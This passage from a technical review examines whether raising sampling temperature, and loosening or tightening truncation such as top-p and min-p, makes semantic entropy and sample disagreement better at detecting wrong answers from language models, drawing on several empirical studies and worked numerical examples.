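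*Beyond Surface Alignment* also found that a base model's branching factor drops quickly once the model is given a short opening in the style of an aligned model. If the opening words cause much of this drop, raising the temperature for the rest of the answer can't recover what a different opening would have led to.

### Similar content without low token entropy

Texts can also be similar in content when the model is free to choose among many words. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models write 30-word stories about Black and White men and women, using 200 prompt templates. In five of the six models, stories about Black people resembled each other more than stories about White people did. Stories about women were more alike than stories about men, also in five models.

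If narrow token choices caused this sameness, token entropy should have been lower for the groups with more similar stories. Lee and Jeon found no difference in token entropy between men and women in any model. The differences by race were small and inconsistent. For example, DeepSeek V3 had slightly lower entropy for stories about Black people, while another model had higher entropy.

They argue that this explains why an earlier study by Lee found that changing the temperature didn't remove the bias. That claim goes beyond their experiment, which didn't vary the temperature. A higher temperature could make every group's stories more varied and still leave a gap between the groups. Their result does show that token entropy doesn't reliably indicate how similar a model's texts are in meaning, at least for short stories.

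Temperature may affect wording more than content in other settings too. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026) compared generated text with reference texts and found that word overlap changed more with temperature than similarity in meaning did. This is only indirect evidence, because the paper didn't compare the samples with each other.

### Wrong answers that keep repeating

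Repetition is a problem only when the repeated answer is wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared self-consistent errors with errors on which the samples differed. They counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at T = 0.5 all had the same wrong meaning.

Semantic entropy distinguished right answers well from errors that varied between samples, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four aligned models and two question sets. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54. It can fall below chance because right answers sometimes vary between samples, which gives them higher entropy than an error that never varies. The gap is partly due to the definition, since self-consistent errors are defined by a lack of variation, which is what semantic entropy measures. Sampling at T = 0.5 also sharpens the distribution, so some of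 these errors would presumably vary at T = 1.

On self-consistent errors, token probabilities in the same experiment had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, similar to Liu's result for token entropy. For two Qwen 2.5 models, the AUROCs were only 0.46 to 0.55, so the probabilities contained little or no signal for a higher temperature to amplify.

Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations did better, scoring 0.75 to 0.86 when Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same question set. The models therefore contain information about repeated errors that their token scores barely reflect, and changing the temperature can't recover it. In two model families, with models of up to 72 billion parameters, the largest models made far fewer varying errors than the smallest but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

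A model may even repeat a wrong answer when it can produce the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one greedy and five at T = 0.5. They then changed the text around each question, for instance by adding a polite request for help with something tricky. In their main tests, the models got about 4% to 14% of these questions wrong.

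Depending on the model and the measure of certainty, 9% to 43% of such errors came with high certainty. For the aligned models, the share was 15% to 31% when certainty was measured by semantic entropy from ten samples at T = 1. High certainty here means a score beyond the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones, so the sampled answers to these questions don't always form a single cluster. Simhi and colleagues report similar results at T = 0.5, which suggests that doubling the temperature didn't eliminate the high-certainty errors, although a threshold fitted separately at each temperature would hide a general rise in entropy.

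Simhi and colleagues sorted 1,000 TriviaQA questions by whether each of three base models answered them correctly always, sometimes or never. They repeated the sorting under eight combinations of settings, which included temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. On average, any two combinations agreed on 92% to 94% of the questions. A model that is never right may still give different wrong answers, so this agreement doesn't mean that errors repeated. It does suggest that raising the temperature to 1.5 mostly preserves correct short answers, which is necessary for the added disagreement to be informative.

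Changing the prompt may expose some errors that resampling misses. Simhi and colleagues used semantic entropy to identify high-certainty errors on Natural Questions with several styles of prompt. For any two styles, only 13% to 27% of the errors found with either style were found with both. That is more than chance would produce, so some errors persist. But most of the answers that were confidently wrong with one prompt were right or less certain with another, without any change in temperature.

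## Whether the added disagreement marks wrong answers

The third premise in the case for raising the temperature is that the new answers appear mainly on questions the model gets wrong. Researchers can test this by sampling answers to the same questions at several temperatures and computing the AUROC at each.

### Why the AUROC can rise and then fall

Suppose a disagreement score records only whether a question's samples split between meanings. Let w be the share of wrong answers whose samples split, and r the share of right answers whose samples split. A wrong answer then outranks a right one with probability w(1 − r), and the two tie with probability wr + (1 − w)(1 − r). Counting ties as half gives

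AUROC = ½ + (w − r) / 2

Raising the temperature improves this score only while it increases disagreement faster on questions the model gets wrong than on those it gets right. For example, suppose each question has two possible answers, each a single token, and the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.95 when that answer is wrong and 0.9999 when it is right. Ten samples per question give the following results.

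| Temperature | Wrong answers that split | Right answers that split | AUROC, split or not | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 87% | 9% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 96% | 36% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 98% | 61% | 0.68 | 0.90 |

Semantic entropy degrades less at high temperatures because it also reflects how evenly the samples split. Both scores eventually decline, even though this example is as favourable to the premise as possible. The model is always less certain when it is wrong, the graded answers never change, and no sample is garbled. The temperature at which each score peaks depends on how sharp the distribution was initially. If training had doubled the log-odds on every question, each row of the table would apply at twice the temperature.

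### A peak at T = 0.5 for a base model

In an early experiment, Kuhn and colleagues varied the sampling temperature of OPT, a model that had only been pretrained, on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy and length-normalized entropy over strings both had their highest AUROC at T = 0.5. Kuhn and colleagues attribute the peak to two competing effects. A higher temperature makes the samples more diverse, so they cover more of the possible meanings, but it also makes the answers less accurate, and more accurate models tend to be better at estimating their uncertainty.

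An aligned model's AUROC may well peak at a different temperature. If alignment training had only raised the probabilities of single-token answers to the power 2.5, the aligned model at T = 1.25 would have the same distribution as the base model at T = 0.5, so its AUROC would peak at T = 1.25. If training had also changed which answers the model prefers, we could infer little about the aligned model's peak from the base model's. Kuhn and colleagues' result is therefore a reason not to assume that hotter samples are more informative, but it isn't evidence against raising an aligned model's temperature.

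### Four models and a mixture of temperatures

In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) tested four models at temperatures from T = 0.1 to T = 1. Three were aligned (Falcon-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct). The fourth, Falcon-40B, was presumably the base version, since they list it without "Instruct". They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and BioASQ (biology), plus all of SVAMP, a smaller set of arithmetic word problems. They drew five samples per question and graded a separate answer drawn at T = 0.1.

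No single temperature was best in every case. With semantic entropy, Falcon-40B did best at T = 0.6 on TriviaQA and T = 0.3 on SVAMP, while Falcon-7B-Instruct did best at T = 1 on TriviaQA. The higher optimum for the aligned model, Falcon-7B-Instruct, on TriviaQA is what we would expect if alignment had sharpened its output distribution, but the two models also differ in size. T = 1 was the highest temperature tested, so the true optimum for Falcon-7B-Instruct could be higher.

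Finding the best temperature for each model and question set requires labelled questions and a lot of sampling. To avoid this, Cecere and colleagues mix temperatures:

1. Choose the lowest and highest temperatures to use, here 0.1 and 1.
2. Space as many temperatures evenly between them as there are samples to draw. For five samples, these are 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.
3. Pick a temperature at random for each sample, without using any temperature twice.
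4. Compute semantic entropy, or any other score based on several samples, as usual.

With five samples and five temperatures, every question gets one sample at each temperature, so the choice of temperatures involves little randomness despite the name Monte Carlo.

They compared mixing with two alternatives that need no tuning on the model and questions being tested: the single temperature that worked best on average for other models and question sets, and a temperature chosen at random. For each, they measured how far the AUROC fell below that of the best fixed temperature. The first row of the next table gives their averages over all the models, question sets and five uncertainty scores. The other rows average their individual results for the count-based version of semantic entropy.

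| Results averaged | Mixing | Best single temperature | Random temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models and scores | 3.77% | 5.34% | 5.85% |
| Three aligned models, semantic entropy | 2.7% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| Falcon-40B, semantic entropy | 1.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

For the three aligned models, mixing temperatures was barely better than using the best single temperature, which was chosen from their results. Most of mixing's advantage on this score came from Falcon-40B, a base model, for which that single temperature did worse than a random one. This is another sign that a temperature that works well for aligned models may not suit a base model. On SVAMP, Falcon-40B's AUROC was 0.626 at the single temperature, compared with 0.746 at its own best temperature.

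The shortfalls come partly from how the comparison was made. Cecere and colleagues picked the best fixed temperature using the test questions, so its score includes some luck. They found no statistically significant difference between it and mixing. But mixing did worse in 55 of the 68 combinations of model, question set and metric, so a small real difference is likely.

Mixing temperatures is a sensible default when tuning isn't possible. But its results are weak evidence for raising the temperature, because the average temperature is 0.55 and no sample was drawn above T = 1. Choosing a temperature at random probably did badly in part because it sometimes picked one near 0.1, where five samples will seldom differ.

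### The graded answer can change with the temperature

Cecere and colleagues kept the graded answer fixed across temperatures. If researchers instead grade a new answer sampled at each temperature, new errors that are easy to detect can raise the AUROC considerably.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly at a low temperature. We then measure disagreement by drawing samples at a higher temperature, and they disagree on 12 of the 30 questions the model got wrong and seven of the 70 it got right. Disagreement predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.40 − 0.10)/2 = 0.65. Now suppose we instead grade one of the higher-temperature samples, and it is wrong on the same 30 questions and on five of those seven. There are now 35 wrong answers, 17 of them on questions where the samples disagree, and 65 right answers, two of them on such questions. The AUROC rises to 0.73, although the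 samples and their disagreement scores are the same. Accuracy has fallen from 70% to 65%, and the 30 original errors are no easier to find.

This effect would make high temperatures look better than they are, so it can't explain why the AUROC in Kuhn and colleagues' sweep fell above T = 0.5. It could explain part of an increase in AUROC in a study that grades the answers sampled at higher temperatures.

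### Counting samples and weighting them by probability

Moslonka and colleagues pointed out that common software reports token probabilities at T = 1 whatever the sampling temperature. Raising the temperature therefore has a different effect on a score that weights answers by these probabilities than on one that counts samples.

Suppose a model gives the single-token answers A and B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Twenty samples at T = 1 would contain about 18 As and two Bs. At T = 2 the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, so twenty samples would contain about 15 As and five Bs. If the software still reports 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 2, the semantic entropy depends on how the score weights the answers.

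| Weight of each answer | Samples at T = 1 | Samples at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Its reported probability, counted once | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Its reported probability, added for every sample | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Suppose a model gives answer A a higher probability than answer B. If the score counts each distinct answer's probability once, B has the same effect whether it appears in one sample or ten, so raising the temperature can change the score only by making B appear at all. Adding the probability of every sample, including repeats, makes the score more sensitive to temperature, but it gives A too much weight because A appears more often and each appearance adds more to the score.

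Whether it is better at high temperatures to weight samples by probability or count them equally depends on what the new samples contain. A garbled sentence has a tiny probability at T = 1, so it hardly affects a weighted score, but it makes up a tenth of a count of ten samples. Weighting thus gives some protection against incoherent text, but it also discounts a real alternative answer that alignment training made very unlikely.

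In practice, the difference between count-based and probability-weighted semantic entropy may be small below T = 1. Across the three models for which Cecere and colleagues report both versions, a random temperature fell short of the best one by an average of 6.9% with counts and 6.8% with probability weights.

A smaller sweep in *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is at least consistent with a difference. It used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with ten samples per question and two measures: semantic entropy weighted by probability, and SelfCheckGPT, which counts how many samples support the model's main answer.

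| Score | T = 0.6 | T = 0.8 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.821 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.874 |

The count-based score kept improving up to T = 1, while semantic entropy levelled off, but the differences are small. These figures appear to be for TriviaQA, because they are close to the paper's main results for this model on that dataset. Those results, averaged over three runs at T = 1, are 0.815 for semantic entropy and 0.859 for SelfCheckGPT. Repeating the experiment at the same temperature therefore changed semantic entropy's AUROC about as much as raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1 did. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC rose by about twice the gap between its two values at T = 1, so its rise is more likely to be real.

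### A sweep up to T = 1.2

*From Tokens to Semantics* is the most direct test of the premise because it reports both how often answers repeated and how well a score detected errors. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), at the bank BNY, tried to detect fabricated answers from GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. They used seven question sets, six with 154 to 200 usable questions each and one with 30. These include a set of finance and law questions, SQuAD, and a set of images of handwritten cheques from which the model had to read the amount. The two sets that matter most for the temperature sweep are HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and AmbigQA, whose questions have more than one right answer.

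They normally drew ten samples at T = 1 and grouped answers into one cluster if their embeddings were similar enough, with a threshold between 0.80 and 0.95 depending on the question set. They also tested temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1 and 1.2. The single-cluster rate generally fell as the temperature rose, but the AUROC did not consistently rise. It moved in opposite directions on the two question sets whose results they describe in detail.

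| Questions | AUROC at T = 0.5 | AUROC at T = 1.2 | Single-cluster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.634 | 0.706 | Fell from 89% to 79% as T rose |
| AmbigQA | 0.700 | 0.461 | Highest at T = 0.5 |

The higher AUROC in each row is also the highest in the sweep for that question set. On HotpotQA, about 20 more questions had differing answers by the end of the sweep, and error detection improved. On AmbigQA, the answers repeated less at T = 1.2 than at T = 0.5, yet the AUROC fell below chance.

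Pawar and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature can bring out alternative meanings but can also add variation unrelated to errors. AmbigQA has many questions on which correct answers can vary. For the question of how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction, so a model that gives all four in different samples has made no mistake.

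However, these AUROCs reflect more than semantic entropy. They are averages over three versions of Stacked, a classifier that Pawar and colleagues trained on labelled questions. Stacked combines a measure of disagreement and the number of clusters with many features of the token probabilities and answer length. A higher temperature affects these other features too, for example because the samples contain less probable tokens. The improvement on HotpotQA could therefore come partly from the token features, although Pawar and colleagues consider it consistent with the drop in repetition.

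The results are also noisy. Pawar and colleagues generated answers from GPT-4.1-mini twice at the default temperature of 1. Between the two runs, the average AUROC of Stacked rose from 0.60 to 0.66 on HotpotQA and fell from 0.55 to 0.46 on AmbigQA. The gain of 0.072 in the HotpotQA sweep is therefore hardly larger than the difference between two runs at the same temperature. The drop of 0.239 in the AmbigQA sweep is much larger, so it is less likely to be due to chance. But some of the variation in that sweep must be noise, because the single-cluster rate was higher at T = 0.5 than at T = 0.3, and a lower temperature should, if anything, increase repetition.

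The text doesn't name the model used in the sweep. It was probably GPT-4.1-mini, since the results of another sensitivity test in the paper match that model's main results. It is also unclear whether the graded answers stayed the same across temperatures.

Despite these problems, the study is good evidence against a general rule that less repetition improves error detection. If raising the temperature added disagreement mainly where the model was wrong, the AUROC should have risen on most question sets as the single-cluster rate fell. The sweep can't rule out that a higher temperature helps on some kinds of question, or that a larger increase would have a clearer effect.

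### Disagreement that the clustering missed

In the same study's main results, semantic entropy at T = 1 was often close to useless. For GPT-4.1-mini, its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.51 on six of the seven sets, and 0.63 on AmbigQA. On HotpotQA it was 0.504, which by the formula for split samples means that right and wrong answers split at almost the same rate. The formula is approximate for semantic entropy, but it fits well when most questions have a single cluster.

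Disagreement can't mark a wrong answer when all the samples fall into one cluster. Among questions that the models got wrong, this happened on 39% in AmbigQA and on 99% in a set of summaries of invented financial texts. Some of this repetition comes from the way the study merges answers, so not all of it is evidence that the models need a higher temperature. In an example from the finance and law questions, the model gives a date as 15 December 2021 instead of 15 December 2022. Embeddings of two answers that differ in one digit are likely to be very similar, so the clustering can treat contradictory answers as agreement.

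Pawar and colleagues also tested a score that uses the similarities directly instead of sorting answers into clusters. It is called von Neumann entropy, and it is computed from the eigenvalues λ of the matrix of similarities, rescaled to sum to one:

S = − Σ_i λ_i log λ_i

For two answers with a similarity of 0.95, the eigenvalues are 0.975 and 0.025, so the entropy is 0.12 nats. Clustering with a threshold of 0.95 would merge them, and the semantic entropy would be zero.

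With GPT-5.4, this change raised the AUROC from 0.492 to 0.750 on the financial summaries and from 0.500 to 0.774 on the cheques, with the temperature still at 1. The samples already differed in ways that tracked errors, but the clustering had discarded those differences. With GPT-4.1-mini, however, the same score reached an AUROC of only 0.468 on the summaries and 0.581 on the cheques. Still, when a model seems to always give the same answer, it is worth checking the clustering before raising the temperature.

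Token probabilities also distinguished some repeated errors from right answers. On questions whose samples formed a single cluster, Pawar and colleagues computed a score from the samples' average token entropy and the variation in their confidence. The median score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones in six of the seven sets. But 21% to 56% of the repeated wrong answers, depending on the set, scored below the median right answer. On these, the model was at least as confident as it usually is when right, so raising the temperature would be unlikely to split them before the right answers.

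### Better detection with less variation

Hu and colleagues found that training that made a model's answers more uniform also made its errors easier to detect, which suggests that detectors did not lack variation between samples. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Mistral 7B), each on 2,500 questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open or SQuAD. They then tested each model on other questions from the same dataset, with ten samples at T = 1.

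Full fine-tuning raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in all nine combinations of model and question set, by between 0.054 and 0.142. On TriviaQA, for instance, it rose from 0.815 to 0.887 for the Llama model. By comparison, AUROC varied by only 0.010 across the Llama temperature sweep. Three methods that train only a small number of additional parameters also raised AUROC on average for every model and question set. Accuracy improved much less, by 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points with these three methods.

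Hu and colleagues link the improvement to more uniform answers. They roughly measure variety in format by the standard deviation of answer length, which fell with the methods that need fewer resources. They also tested whether a prompt could do the same by giving the original Llama model example questions with short answers.

| Questions | Spread of answer length, before and after | AUROC of semantic entropy, before and after |
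|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 5.02, 9.01 | 0.701, 0.675 |
| TriviaQA | 4.30, 4.42 | 0.815, 0.807 |
| SQuAD | 4.72, 2.42 | 0.715, 0.767 |

The AUROC improved only on SQuAD, the only dataset where the prompt made answer lengths more uniform. This is plausibly because clustering sometimes separates a short answer from a longer version of the same claim, which adds disagreement on right answers. Samples that share a format produce fewer of these false splits, so more of the remaining disagreement is about facts.

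This is a correlation across three question sets for one model, and length is a crude measure of format. Fine-tuning may also have changed the distribution of answers in ways unrelated to format. But the correlation is a problem for the case for raising temperature, because a higher temperature varies the format along with the content. If a model's answers already vary in length and phrasing, raising the temperature could add more false disagreements than real ones. It should work better when the prompt or the training keeps answers to a few words.

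### The range the sweeps cover

The next table lists the sweeps by model type. It also includes Lamb and colleagues' comparison of T = 0.5 and T = 1 with fitted temperatures, because it measured AUROC at higher temperatures than any of the sweeps.

| Study | Model type | Temperatures | Where the AUROC was highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | Base (OPT) | From below 0.5 to at least 1 | 0.5 |
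| Cecere and colleagues | Probably base (Falcon-40B) | 0.1 to 1 | 0.6 on TriviaQA, 0.3 on SVAMP |
| Cecere and colleagues | Aligned (three models) | 0.1 to 1 | Varies; 1 for Falcon-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA |
| Hu and colleagues | Aligned (Llama 3.2 3B) | 0.6 to 1 | 0.8 for semantic entropy, 1 for SelfCheckGPT |
| Pawar and colleagues | Aligned (model not named) | 0.3 to 1.2 | 1.2 on HotpotQA, 0.5 on AmbigQA |
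| Lamb and colleagues | Aligned (three models) | 0.5, 1 and fitted values up to 2.41 | Usually the fitted value, by a small margin |

The base models did best at T = 0.3 to 0.6. Several of the aligned models did best at the highest temperature in their sweep, which suggests that the best temperature is often higher for aligned models than for base models, and sometimes above 1. The drop on AmbigQA is a clear exception. The comparison is loose because the models also differ in size and age, and none of these studies tested a range of temperatures on both the base and aligned versions of the same model.

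Lamb and colleagues' results make a large improvement above T = 1.2 less likely, at least for short answers. But fitting picks one temperature for each question set, so it doesn't show where the AUROC peaks or how quickly it falls above the peak. Liu's experiment went up to T = 1.5 but didn't measure the AUROC. Finding the peak would require sampling an aligned model at temperatures from T = 1 to perhaps T = 3, keeping the graded answer fixed, and checking at each temperature that the samples were still coherent. Running the same sweep on its base model would show whether alignment had moved the peak by the amount that sharpening predicts.

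## What high temperature and looser truncation cost

The fourth premise in the case for raising the temperature is that the loss in quality is acceptable. How much quality is lost depends heavily on the length of the answer.

### How small chances compound

If each token has a probability e of being unsuitable, an answer of L tokens avoids unsuitable tokens altogether with probability

(1 − e)^L

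If each token independently has a 0.5% chance of being a sampling error, 61% of 100-token answers contain no errors, compared with only 13% if the chance is 2%. For five-token answers, the figures are 98% and 90%, so a temperature that ruins a paragraph may do little harm to a name or a date.

The probability e also rises steeply with temperature. Suppose a model at every step gives its most likely token a probability of 97.9%, one sensible alternative 2%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens equal shares of the remaining 0.1%. Without truncation, the results are as follows.

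| Temperature | Chance of an unsuitable token | 5-token answers that escape | 100-token answers that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 1.2 | 1.4% | 93% | 24% |
| 1.3 | 3.8% | 82% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 16.9% | 40% | 0% |

Raising the temperature increases the smallest probabilities by the largest factors. At T = 1.5, the sensible alternative is about three times as likely as it was at T = 1, but each unsuitable token is about 170 times as likely. Real distributions vary from step to step, so the temperatures in the table don't apply to any particular model.

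One bad token can also damage the text that follows, because the model computes every later token from what it has already written. A wrong digit in the middle of a calculation usually leads to a wrong result, and a stray fragment of code may make more code the most likely continuation. Sometimes the model recovers, and then the formula overstates the damage.

The difference between long and short answers appears in Nguyen and colleagues' results for Mistral 7B without truncation. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its working, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 cut accuracy from 17.5% to zero. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, accuracy went from 22.8% to 25.2%. Guessing would score about 25% on GPQA, so the GPQA scores are weak evidence of the model's knowledge of science. But the two results together suggest that the model could still name an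 option at a temperature where it could no longer finish a calculation.

### Measured losses of accuracy

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine models multiple-choice problems and found no statistically significant change in accuracy between T = 0 and T = 1.

More recent results vary a lot between models. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 openly released models at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 1.3 on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered MMLU-Pro scores by 17 to 38 percentage points for six models and by at most 10 for the other seven.

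The lost accuracy came from outputs that ran to the token limit or never stated an answer. So the higher temperature mostly stopped the models from finishing, and an unfinished output gives the reader no alternative answer to consider. But a program can easily recognise and discard an output with no answer, which it couldn't do with a fluent wrong answer.

Some models lose accuracy even below T = 1. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports tests of six models on mechanical engineering tasks at 12 temperatures from 0 to 1. The success rate of ministral-3, a 14-billion-parameter model, fell from 54% to 42% over this range, while two Gemma 4 models hardly changed. The remaining models also got worse as the temperature rose when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned first, it did better at higher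 temperatures.

That is surprising if only compounding is considered, because reasoning makes the output much longer. Perhaps the model rarely samples an unsuitable token at temperatures up to 1, or can correct a mistake later in its reasoning. One model is too little evidence to decide between these explanations, and the tests didn't go above T = 1.

Losses look smaller on questions about a supplied text. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), a measure of factual alignment changed by no more than 0.02 for most models between T = 0 and T = 1. The older Falcon-7B was the exception, falling from 0.60 to 0.47 on one question set.

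Alignment training may make a model more tolerant of high temperatures. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B, combining up to 128 samples for each answer. The base model was most accurate in the lowest range of temperatures, the instruction-tuned version in a higher range, and a version tuned for the task in the highest. These results are what we would expect from sharpening, and unlike the AUROC sweeps, they compare base and aligned versions of one model. But they measure accuracy, so they don't show that the aligned model's disagreement becomes more informative. With only a few samples per question, lower temperatures tended to give better accuracy.

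### More variety and more invalid answers

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) studied variety on questions that have no right answer. They had Phi-3-mini, a small instruction-tuned model, answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes. The model answered as a member of one of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives. In one version, a prompt described the group. The other, OpinionGPT, added a small set of parameters for each group, trained on Reddit posts from its members.

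They compared five temperatures on variance and dissimilarity. Variance is the spread of the answers to a question, adjusted for the length of its scale. Dissimilarity is the distance between the model's answers and those of the real group, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible difference).

| Temperature | Variance, OpinionGPT | Variance, prompted | Dissimilarity, OpinionGPT | Dissimilarity, prompted |
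|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.104 | 0.068 | 0.223 | 0.235 |
| 0.7 | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.214 | 0.230 |
| 0.8 | 0.108 | 0.073 | 0.205 | 0.224 |
| 0.9 | 0.109 | 0.075 | 0.198 | 0.219 |
| 1.0 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.192 | 0.213 |

At each step up, the answers became more varied and closer to those of real people. The procedure discards outputs that match none of the options before computing the distributions, so garbled text can't explain the added variance. Pavlovic and Poesio likewise report in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* that simple parameter adjustments can bring a model's answers closer to human opinion on subjective tasks.

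However, invalid responses also increased markedly, especially from OpinionGPT. Williams and colleagues don't give the rate at each temperature. They chose T = 0.9 as a compromise, at which 5.5% to 14.4% of OpinionGPT's responses were invalid, depending on the group. The range was 5.1% to 6.2% for the prompted version and 0.1% to 2.8% for the people surveyed. Both models' rates are high for a task that only requires copying one option from a list.

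The gain in variety was also small compared with the gain from training. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 increased the prompted version's variance by 0.010, but OpinionGPT's variance was already 0.036 higher than the prompted version's at T = 0.6. Even at T = 0.9, with 500 samples per question, the prompted version gave the same answer in every valid sample to between 6 and 17 of the 193 questions.

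These results are about matching the spread of opinion in a population, which is a different goal from detecting errors. They show that a higher temperature can restore meaningful variety, and that invalid answers can become a problem at temperatures below 1.

### What truncation does to a heated distribution

Truncation can limit the damage from a higher temperature, but it may also remove the alternatives that make a higher temperature worth using. The earlier example, with one leading token, one sensible alternative and 10,000 unsuitable tokens, shows both effects. In this example, the software applies the temperature before truncating.

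| Setting | Leading token | Sensible alternative | All unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 97.9% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| T = 1.5, no truncation | 77.3% | 5.8% | 16.9% |
| T = 1.5, top-p at 0.9 | 85.9% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| T = 1.5, min-p at 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 1.5, min-p at 0.05 | 93.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 90%. At T = 1, the leading token alone is enough. At T = 1.5, the two sensible tokens total only 83%, so top-p also keeps about 4,100 unsuitable ones. A fixed p therefore gives less protection against unsuitable tokens at high temperatures, when they are more likely to be sampled.

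The min-p cutoff depends only on the leading token, so the number of unsuitable tokens makes no difference. Because of the way temperature changes the ratios between probabilities, a min-p threshold of m keeps token i if

p_i / p_max ≥ m^T

where both probabilities are the ones at T = 1. At T = 1.5, a threshold of 0.1 keeps tokens that originally had at least 3.2% of the leading token's probability, and a threshold of 0.05 keeps those with at least 1.1%. The sensible alternative has 2.0%, so it survives only at 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues recommend thresholds between 0.05 and 0.1, and in this example the choice within that range decides whether the samples can disagree at all.

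Someone who uses min-p to keep high-temperature samples from an aligned model readable could remove the disagreement they were looking for. A rough estimate from Liu's temperature experiment put the leading answer at 99.7% on questions where the model repeated itself. If a single alternative has the other 0.3%, the formula implies that min-p at 0.1 removes it at every temperature below about 2.5, and min-p at 0.05 removes it below about 1.9.

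The order of the two steps also matters. If the software truncates before applying temperature, it keeps the same tokens at every temperature. In the example, top-p at 0.9 would then keep only the leading token, and raising the temperature would have no effect. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues describe top-k, top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature, and propose a cutoff computed from the token scores to make truncation independent of temperature.

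No cutoff works perfectly if sensible and unsuitable tokens are mixed together in the ranking. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested this on open-ended writing prompts:

1. They took the beginning of a text and listed the model's candidates for the next token in order of probability.
2. They added each candidate in turn and let the model finish the text by always choosing its most likely token.
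3. Another language model judged whether the finished text was grammatical and made sense, and the candidate counted as valid if it did.

In a story-writing example with Qwen3.5-35B, the researchers followed the model's token ranking down to the 80,000th token. The share of valid tokens dropped sharply near the top, but more valid ones kept appearing far down the list. Loosening the cutoff to recover those tokens therefore also lets in invalid ones. This trade-off got worse at each step when the researchers repeated the procedure for up to three consecutive tokens. Larger models did only slightly better.

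They also prove that these losses compound. If a cutoff strict enough to keep the text valid discards a fixed fraction of the valid continuations at each of m positions, the share of valid texts the model can still produce shrinks exponentially with m. For example, if the cutoff keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each position, 11% of the valid texts remain after ten positions and about 1% after 20.

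This is a serious limit for stories, which have many good continuations. It matters less for short factual answers, where one or two tokens may decide the answer. Error detection also has a different standard of validity. A readable wrong answer is a useful sample, so a cutoff only has to remove text that doesn't answer the question.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claim that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their GSM8K results for Mistral 7B are the clearest evidence for the high-temperature part of the claim.

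| Sampling method | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 29.6% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

At T = 1.5, min-p was the only one of the three methods that still solved a substantial share of the problems, but it had lost about half of its T = 0.7 accuracy. By T = 3, it had lost all of it. Accuracy on GPQA with min-p also fell for a much larger model, with 123 billion parameters, from 38.2% at T = 0.5 to 27.5% at T = 2.

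Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories by Llama 3 70B and reported that min-p scored higher than top-p for both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) dispute this in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. They found that the original analysis had left out a third of the scores, those for sampling with temperature alone. Using the full data for the more diverse settings, they ran 12 comparisons between min-p and the other two methods. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but in only one, for quality at T = 3, after they corrected for the number of tests.

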